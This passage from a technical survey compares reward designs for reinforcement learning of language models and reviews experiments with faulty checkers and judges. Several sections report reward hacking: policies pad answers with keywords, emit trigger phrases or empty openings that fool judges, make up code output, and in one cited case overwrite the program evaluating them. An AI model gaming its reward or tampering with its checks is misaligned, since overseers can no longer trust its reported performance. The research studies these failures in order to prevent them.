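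Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, build a checker from good answers to the same prompt. Their method is called RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference answers, lists the key points an answer should make, and picks out short keywords for each point. During training, a program extracts those keywords from the policy's answer and finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts. The score for a key point is

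score = length of the shared sequence / number of keywords in the longer list

Suppose the reference states that the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean, and the keywords are "arithmetic mean", "at least" and "geometric mean". An answer with the same keywords in the same order scores 3/3. If an answer swaps the two means, the longest sequence it shares with the reference is one keyword, so it scores 1/3. An answer that lists all three keywords four times contains twelve keywords, so it scores 3/12. Counting only which keywords appear would give all three answers full marks. In training with that simpler rule, the policy padded its answers with keywords, and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

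Even the better rule can't detect a denial, so "It is false that the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean" also scores 3/3. The program checks a structural property, namely which words occur and in what order, and the developer relies on answers with the right words usually having the right meaning.

The other half of the reward comes from short programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check whether the answer resembles the reference in length, formatting and other measurable features. On five open-ended benchmarks, an untuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 9.6 before training.

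| Training signal | Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference answers | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Judge with rubrics | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| Imitating reference answers | 100,000 | 30.5 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 |

GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in the rubric baseline, seems to have been more useful for writing good answers in advance than for marking the policy's answers one at a time. Running the checks also added under 1% to training time, compared with 8% for the reward model.

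A reference answer can supply a reward without being matched against the model's answer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the policy write out its reasoning, and they then calculate the probability it assigns to the reference answer given that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward.

Write x for the prompt, c for the reasoning and a* for the reference answer. The aim is to raise the probability of a* averaged over all the reasoning the policy might produce, which is too much to calculate. The method, JEPO, instead raises a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

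log p(a* | x) = log E[p(a* | x, c)] ≥ E[log p(a* | x, c)]

If two attempts at reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the logarithm of the average probability is −0.69, and the average of the log probabilities is −0.92. An improved version of JEPO averages the probabilities from several attempts before taking the logarithm, which brings the bound closer to the true value. Each update also includes an imitation term that trains the policy to produce the reference answer after its own reasoning.

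On a mathematics benchmark with short answers, JEPO did about as well as training with a checker. A second dataset had about 22,000 training problems, and the researchers estimated that the checker couldn't verify at least 40% of them. There JEPO did slightly better than training with the checker when scoring included a judge's second look at the answers the program had rejected.

The results on proofs are much weaker evidence. After training, the model assigned higher probability to held-out reference proofs than a model trained by imitation did, but nobody graded the proofs it wrote. The two measures don't always improve together. On the second dataset, training with a checker made the model's answers more accurate without making the reference answers more probable. A good proof can also differ from the reference. For example, the inequality between the means can be proved algebraically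 or from the shape of the logarithm's curve. If the stored proof is the algebraic one, reasoning that leads to the other could receive very little reward.

### Comparing answers with each other

When several answers are about equally good, a judge that marks each one separately may give scores that differ mostly by chance. *ArenaRL* (2026) therefore has a judge compare the answers in a group through a tournament. It turns the resulting ranks into rewards, with rank 0 for the best of N answers:

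reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Four ranked answers earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These numbers are the same whether the answers are all excellent, all terrible or nearly equal in quality. *ArenaRL* applies the method to agents that plan trips and do research on the web, and the judge compares their reasoning and tool use as well as their final answers.

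Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons. Writing-Zero, a 2025 method for creative writing, needs only seven because it picks one answer at random and compares the others with it. The scores therefore depend on which answer is picked, since a mediocre answer looks good beside a poor one.

*Tournament Style RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, rewards answers by comparing them with a fixed set of references. Before training, the researchers collect and rank a small set of reference answers of varying quality. A judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. An answer that beats seven of ten references earns 0.7. When answers in a group are compared only with each other, their win rates always average 0.5, however good the answers are. Win rates against fixed references rise as the policy improves, but they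 can't exceed 1, so a policy that always beats every reference needs harder ones. On four subjective tasks and two models, the method did better than existing ones, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its answers.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much comparison adds to a rubric. The baseline was Rubrics as Rewards, which Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025 for medical and scientific questions. In the baseline, a judge reads an answer with the whole rubric and returns one score between 0 and 1. In the new method, a frozen copy of the original policy compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's score on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

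A model can serve as its own judge here because it picks out good stories more reliably than it writes them. When Qwen3-4B chose the best of several stories it had written, GPT-5.2 preferred that story to a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when Qwen3-4B had more stories to choose from.

The researchers also trained the model to answer health questions and tested it on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which each health conversation has its own rubric.

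| Training method for Qwen3-4B | Stories: win rate against the original model | HealthBench: gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| One score, whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | – |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

When criteria were introduced gradually, switching from scores to comparisons added 18 percentage points for stories but only about one for health. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criterion. A judge can consistently score whether an answer lists all the side effects of a suggested treatment, because that is fairly definite. It is easier to judge whether a story has a clear plot structure by comparing it with another story. This fits the finding that mathematicians agree about which proofs are beautiful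 but not about how beautiful each one is.

GPT-5.2 judged the stories to produce the win rates in the table. Three professional annotators also judged 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, with all three agreeing on 70.8% of pairs. They compared it only with the original model, so the evidence that it beats Rubrics as Rewards comes only from language models. Those models' judgements could depend on whether they are asked to compare stories or score them. On another writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a lower average rubric score than the original model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

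The health results have a different weakness. The researchers derived their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model was trained on much the same points it was tested on. On the part of the benchmark that uses only criteria independently validated by several medical professionals, the gain was 25.4%, compared with 7.5% for Rubrics as Rewards. Their agreement is a good reason to trust that the criteria matter, but it doesn't show that a model applies them correctly to a given answer.

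### What the programs decide and who scores the result

These methods differ in how much a program decides during training and in how independent the final test is.

| Method | What a program establishes in training | Where the judgement comes from | Who scored the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | the few items with an exact test | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | a program on IFEval, judges elsewhere |
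| *Writer-R1* | nothing about quality | Qwen3-32B | judges and four experts |
| Multiple choice | which option the policy picked | recorded preferences | judges, and programs on two benchmarks |
| RLVRR | keywords, their order, length and format | GPT-4o-mini's references | judges, and a program on IFEval |
| JEPO | how probable the reference answer is | whoever wrote the reference | a program and a judge for short answers, nobody for proofs |
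| *Tournament Style RL* | nothing about quality | a judge and ranked references | people, in blind comparisons, among other tests |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | nothing about quality | a copy of the original policy | judges, and people for stories |

Only the checklists let a program check any part of the request itself, and only for items such as whether a word is present. RLVRR and JEPO check how an answer or its reasoning relates to a stored text. In the other methods, a program at most counts votes or compares letters. These methods organize the judgement better but still depend on it.

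Most of the studies used different judge models for training and testing, which gives some protection against a policy that has only learned to exploit one judge's biases. The protection is weaker if the two judges share those biases. In *Writer-R1*, for example, Qwen3-32B scored the training outputs, and the benchmark's judge is a smaller Qwen model. If both judges score long answers or confident openings higher, they will agree that a policy has improved when it has only learned to produce them. The blind comparisons by people are therefore the most valuable results here, though they are also the rarest.

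### Combining scores

A weighted average lets one property make up for another. Suppose a second version of the one-page answer is clear and pleasant, with a sound proof and sound citations, but gives the total of the three costs as $2,580 instead of $2,480. On the rubric above, it loses only the one point for the total and scores 0.9, while the correct but clumsy page scores 0.8. In a group of these two pages, GRPO would give the page with the wrong total an advantage of +1 and the correct page −1.

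The developer could increase the weight of the total. Clarity and prose together have a weight of 4, so the total needs a weight above 4 to guarantee that a page with the wrong sum never beats one that gets everything right. The proof and the citations each need a weight above 4 for the same reason, and every new style criterion raises that threshold.

A gate avoids this arithmetic. It gives a page no credit unless all the essential criteria hold:

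reward = (total is right) × (proof holds) × (citations support their claims) × weighted average

Each bracket is 1 or 0. The false page now scores 0 and the correct one still scores 0.8, whatever the weights. The blocking criteria in Cognition's FrontierCode work as this kind of gate.

The disadvantage is that a gate gives no credit for partial success. If a policy gets all three essentials right in 10% of its attempts, no page will earn a reward in 43% of groups of eight, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. The weighted average would still distinguish a page with one mistake from a page with three. A developer could therefore start with the average and add the gate once the policy succeeds more often.

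Pareto ranking needs no weights. It places one answer above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The false page has better prose and the correct page has the right total, so neither ranks above the other and the falsehood goes unpenalized. The method also ranks fewer pairs of answers as the rubric grows. If scores on different criteria are independent and never tie, one answer in a pair ranks above the other half the time with two criteria, but only about 6% of the time with five.

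Some methods average a checker's score with a judge's. As with any sum, a high score on one can then offset a low score on the other. RLVRR, for example, gives keywords and style equal weight, so an answer with perfect style and none of the keywords still scores 0.5.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) applies the checker first. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the checker's verdict counts. If the answers all get the same verdict, a judge compares every pair, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. Well-written wrong answers therefore can't beat correct ones, and the policy can learn from groups it otherwise couldn't learn from. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage over training with the checker alone grew as training went on. As the policy improved, more groups contained only correct answers, so more groups went to the judge.

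When every answer in a group is wrong, however, the tournament rewards whichever one the judge likes best, which may be the closest to a solution or only the most persuasive. In one version of their method, Tang and colleagues use the checker if at least one attempt passes, and otherwise reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. This keeps the reward tied to a correct answer, but it requires a reference answer for each problem.

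Developers can also choose the scorer for each prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 mathematics problems scored by a checker and 5,000 open-ended prompts scored by RLVRR. It averaged 51.9 on mathematics benchmarks, the same as a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. On open-ended benchmarks, it averaged 30.7, while the mathematics-only model averaged 22.6. Replacing RLVRR with a reward model lowered the mixed-training averages to 50.4 on mathematics and 28.2 on open-ended benchmarks.

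Sorting by prompt doesn't help with the one-page answer, because its single prompt needs several scorers. A gate can reliably protect the total score, but the citation gate depends on a judge. Whenever the judge wrongly accepts a citation, a well-written false claim passes and receives full credit for style.

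## Training experiments in which the scorer is wrong

The harm a wrong score does depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause the error. Random errors mostly slow training, but errors triggered by something the policy can learn to produce, such as an opening phrase, can stop it from improving or undo what it has learned.

### Random errors

Suppose a scorer accepts good answers at rate t and bad ones at rate f, and the policy's answer is good with probability p. The average score is then

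expected score = pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

If a scorer accepts good answers with probability t and bad answers with probability f, a policy that gives good answers a fraction p of the time has an average score of f + (t − f)p. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a policy that improves from 20% to 60% good answers raises its average score from 0.26 to 0.58, where a perfect scorer would have raised it from 0.2 to 0.6. The errors shrink the reward for improving by a fifth, but training still favours good answers as long as t exceeds f. If the two are equal, the average score doesn't depend on quality, and if f is larger, training favours bad answers.

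GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scoring errors do more harm on hard prompts. If half the answers are good, a good answer's advantage exceeds a bad one's by 2 on average with a perfect scorer and by 1.6 with this one. If only 1% are good, the gap falls from about 10 with a perfect scorer to 2.6 with this one, because 11 of every 12 answers it accepts are bad.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what this implies over a whole training run. In their model, accuracy on a prompt climbs towards 100% whenever t exceeds f, provided that the policy already sometimes answers correctly. Scoring errors then affect only the speed, and false negatives slow the last stage most. If the scorer accepts every good answer, doubling the length of a long run cuts the remaining share of bad answers to about a quarter, but if it rejects some good ones, doubling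 only halves that share. This is because, when nearly every answer is good, most of the zeros are mistakes and obscure the few that are correct. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems confirmed that training helps when t exceeds f and does damage when f exceeds t.

Real training runs tolerate a good deal of random error, though less than the model predicts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple programming problems and reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Without errors, the trained model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. With up to 20% of groups reversed, its score stayed within 1 percentage point of that on average, and with 30% it fell by 2 points. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. Because there were only 90 held-out problems and a few runs per setting,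 the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm than reversing the results of whole groups together. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with group errors. One likely reason is that if all eight scores in a group of correct answers flip together, the scores stay equal and the model learns nothing from them, but if only one flips, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.6.

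Scoring errors also harm some models much more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although t − f was still 0.4. The theory also predicts full recovery only with unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original model. In another study, with that penalty and a fixed number of steps, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 31 points, depending on the model.

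### When random scores help

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training with random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct scores. Random scores reward right and wrong answers equally often (t equals f), so the policy should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random scores or got worse.

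The researchers' explanation starts with the cap that GRPO puts on each update. With a cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach, and a lower limit of 0.72, which it can. For tokens that are already likely, the cap therefore blocks some decreases but no increases, so random updates strengthen existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was to reason by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers. The share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

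*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to benchmark problems in Qwen's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random scores did not meaningfully improve performance on newly generated calculations, which no model could have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers of the network through which such training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

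*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains from random scores on a model outside the Qwen-Math family, and finds that the cap only makes the policy's outputs less varied, without supplying a useful signal. The experiments used different prompts, models and settings, so the cause remains open. A higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the scorer was informative. To show that, a researcher needs a comparison run with random scores, and test problems newer than the model.

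### Errors a policy can learn to cause

The derivation above treats t and f as fixed, but training can change f. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it accepts any answer with a certain opening phrase, and 1% of the policy's bad answers start that way. Then t starts at 1 and f at 0.01, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. An answer with the phrase always scores 1, while an answer without it scores p on average, so if the policy is right 20% of the time, using the phrase raises the average score by 0.8. As training makes the phrase more common, f rises towards t and the score stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

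In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, the two models they trained improved from about 20% correct to 90%. Random errors only delayed this improvement. Systematic false negatives also only delayed it, because the model could learn to avoid whatever made the checker reject correct answers. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at the sums.

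False positives were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50 and progress stopped. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. Accuracy stalled at 64% with a polite opening word, because the policy added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly. It fell to 0.6% with a word that the model associated with programming, because the policy started writing code and making up the code's output.

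Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the triggering behaviour is before training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. Common behaviour leads to collapse if it accompanies wrong answers, while accuracy levels off if it accompanies right ones. Rare behaviour usually does less harm. It dies out if it accompanies wrong answers, but training can amplify it along with correct reasoning if it accompanies right ones.

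A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. A checker that accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

Some systematic false positives are not exploitable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, scoring its programs with either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, scored with the larger set of tests, the model trained with that set was only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap above about 0.75 points. Of the programs that passed the original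 tests but failed the larger set, about 48% had real bugs, and the rest failed only because of quirks in the tests.

The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. The bugs differed from task to task, so the policy couldn't learn a trick on one and reuse it on another. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. The share may grow with larger models or longer runs, which have a better chance of finding a general weakness. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

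### Checkers, judges and reward models compared

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for all three kinds of scorer. For the reward model in the table, a cut-off turned the score into a pass or a fail. The reward model had a different test set from the other two scorers, so the direction of the errors is more informative than small differences in the error rates.

| Scorer | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | t − f |
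|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model with a cut-off (AceMath-7B) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which delays learning. But policies can still exploit a checker that tests only a proxy for the intended property. For example, one logic checker compared predicted labels but not the rule that should produce them, and policies trained against it learned to list the labels one by one.

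Judges mostly err by accepting outputs they should reject, often because of surface features. Llama-3-70B accepted generic openings with no solution behind them 81% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them only 6% of the time. In one training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted of only such an opening. Models that output only a verdict or a score were fooled less often by these simple patterns than judges that write out their reasoning.

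When there is no cut-off score, a reward model typically errs by ranking the worse of two answers higher. These errors matter more as training continues, because a score is partly quality and partly error, and selecting for high scores selects for both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error accounts on average for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. Quality would still rise, but more slowly. Quality can start to fall once the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on and the errors grow.

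*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. As a policy optimised a learned reward model, its quality by a better standard rose, peaked and then declined, which researchers call over-optimisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same curve with a judge and rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same policy's answers to separate test questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

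Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to the judge so that their effects would be visible. The policy got a bonus whenever its answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout. In six of eight settings, it learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training, much as in the experiments with sums. In the other two settings, it never found the bonus, probably because the feature was too rare. Training with an unmodified judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with one of the added biases lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

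### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. Either the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the answer meets the criteria but the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy every 25 steps with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. At each checkpoint the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous checkpoint but credited now:

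exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 50 and the whole panel rejects credits totaling 20, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
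|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, about 10% of the weak judge's medical rulings were false positives, according to the panel's majority. The rate among new credits is much higher because training amplifies the judge's mistakes. Part of the later rise could occur because correct new credits become scarcer as the policy runs out of criteria it can really meet, so wrong ones make up a larger share.

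On HealthBench, an outside measure, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three types:

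- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. An answer might give a drug's dose but not its main risk, when the criterion requires both.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge infers a statement that the answer never makes, or overlooks that a required reason or qualification is missing.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer mentions a related concept or the right general topic, but not the specific point.

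The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore reduce errors with either judge, but only errors of the first type.

### What a better judge cannot fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The three panel models rated the trained policy higher on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubrics, but rated the original model higher on 78.4% when they graded without them.

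On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. In science the result was closer, but the trained policy still won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a statement was true or that penalised unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric's author can list the facts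 a good answer should contain but can't list every falsehood or digression that might appear with them.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the policy on rubrics with a different balance. The graders without rubrics were language models, and physicians might value completeness more than these graders did. But language model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is hard to attribute to that bias.

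### Cheap judges that work

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a later study from Plesner's group, seems to suggest the opposite. It trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using judges ranging from very cheap to expensive. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small model with downloadable weights.

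Averaged across comparisons, training with Gemma 4 26B cut grading costs by 98.8% relative to the reference judges. The resulting models scored 0.010 lower (about one point out of 100) than those trained with the best judge tried, and achieved 95% of the improvement possible with that judge. Always picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% but achieved 82% of the improvement, and only 46% in one of the medical comparisons.

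The one-point gap doesn't show how Gemma compares with the reference judges as a trainer, because the reference judges were too expensive to use in training. The researchers also chose Gemma after seeing how well it had worked. Agreement with the reference judges only roughly predicted training results. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges more often. Training with very poor judges left the smallest model well below its untrained score.

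The two studies are compatible on judge errors, since both found that a very inaccurate judge does harm and that a reasonably accurate one is enough to keep the rubric score meaningful. An inexpensive judge is not necessarily a weak one, and the price of a competent judge has fallen quickly. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, was one of the inexpensive candidates in the other study.

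The studies differ in what they could observe beyond the rubric score. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the reference judges applied the same kind of rubric in the final test as the cheap judges had in training. Two policies that score 0.45 and 0.46 on the listed criteria may both have become wordier and less accurate in ways that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy looked like a clear success until the graders judged it without the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* therefore supports using a cheaper judge once the rubric is sound, but it can't show that the rubric is sound. People, or graders working without a rubric, could test that directly by comparing the paper's trained models with the originals.

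### Remedies

If a perfect but expensive checker exists, a developer can use it for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but it had to be used every second step to prevent collapse. The policies still kept producing the feature that made the faulty checker accept an answer. Once every answer had that feature, the faulty checker accepted them all, so the policies learned only from the correct checker.

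Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, this training cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that fooled these judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves a random share of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step. Every answer in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" then adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is left out. The average incentive changes only in scale, so any benefit must come from making rewards that depend on a single criterion less reliable. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition and have not established the mechanism.

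Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest medical gain was 3 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, at a dropout rate of 50%, both criteria in a pair are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping near-duplicates together improved the results further.

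Dropout hardly changed the best medical score during training, which was 31.2% without it and 31.5% with it. Both scores are higher than the late average with dropout, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped at least as much as dropout did. Finding that moment normally requires a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that doesn't need one. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability usually stopped rising within 100 steps of when the panel's score did.

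None of these methods adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses credit and a reviewer approves. In one example, the rubric checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The flawed answer does so but places Paris in Asia, so the revised rubric also checks the location.

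After up to seven rounds, scores based on the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best existing method. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came more from better criteria than from extra ones. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws without writing answers that contained them.

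The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, while rubrics written in one go raised it to 30.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the revised rubrics beat the ones written in one go by only 0.7 points. AlpacaEval's judge doesn't use the training rubric, so its scores could reflect some of what the rubric left out. But that judge was GPT-4.1, and language models also wrote the attacks and confirmed the flaws, so a flaw that none of them detects would remain after every round.

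## What developers use and what deployed systems show

Most controlled experiments on scorers use small models and change one thing at a time. Companies that build widely used models combine several scorers in one training run, and some describe the combination in technical reports.

### How developers divide the work

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its rewards in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only rewards computed by programs. One program compared final answers with a key or ran code against tests, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The two scores counted equally. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

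DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the main model, DeepSeek added a score for the share of words in the target language, a structural property that stands in for readability, an evaluative one. Reasoning with 950 of 1,000 words in that language earns 0.95. When every answer in a group is correct and has the right format, their total scores differ only because of this score. Adding it slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

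For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and that model scored only the part of the output after the reasoning. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged these pairs, although DeepSeek says that its reward models capture human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference, and they made sure the preferred and rejected answers were similar in length. DeepSeek trained the safety model on answers labelled safe or unsafe, and that model scored the reasoning as well.

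DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable score, such as writing, it relied more on imitating human-annotated examples.

A year later, *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, described a similar mixture of rules, reward models that score the finished answer, and generative reward models, which are language models used as judges. Z.ai uses this mixture in general training to improve basic correctness, emotional intelligence and qualities specific to each task. It also uses answers by human experts as examples of style, because models optimised only on model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.

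The large American companies publish less about their rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It doesn't give the weights or identify the scorer for each property. Anthropic has published the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. Such a document shows what a developer wants to reward, but not how the developer scores it.

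| Property | Scorer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer to a mathematics problem is right | checker with an answer key | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Code passes its tests | checker that runs the code | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Reasoning has the right tags and language | checker | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Answer is helpful | reward model trained on another model's choices | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Answer and reasoning are safe | reward model trained on safety labels | *DeepSeek-R1* |
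| Correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality | rules, reward models and judges together | *GLM-5* |
| Style resembles skilled human writing | no separate scorer named; expert answers serve as examples | *GLM-5* |
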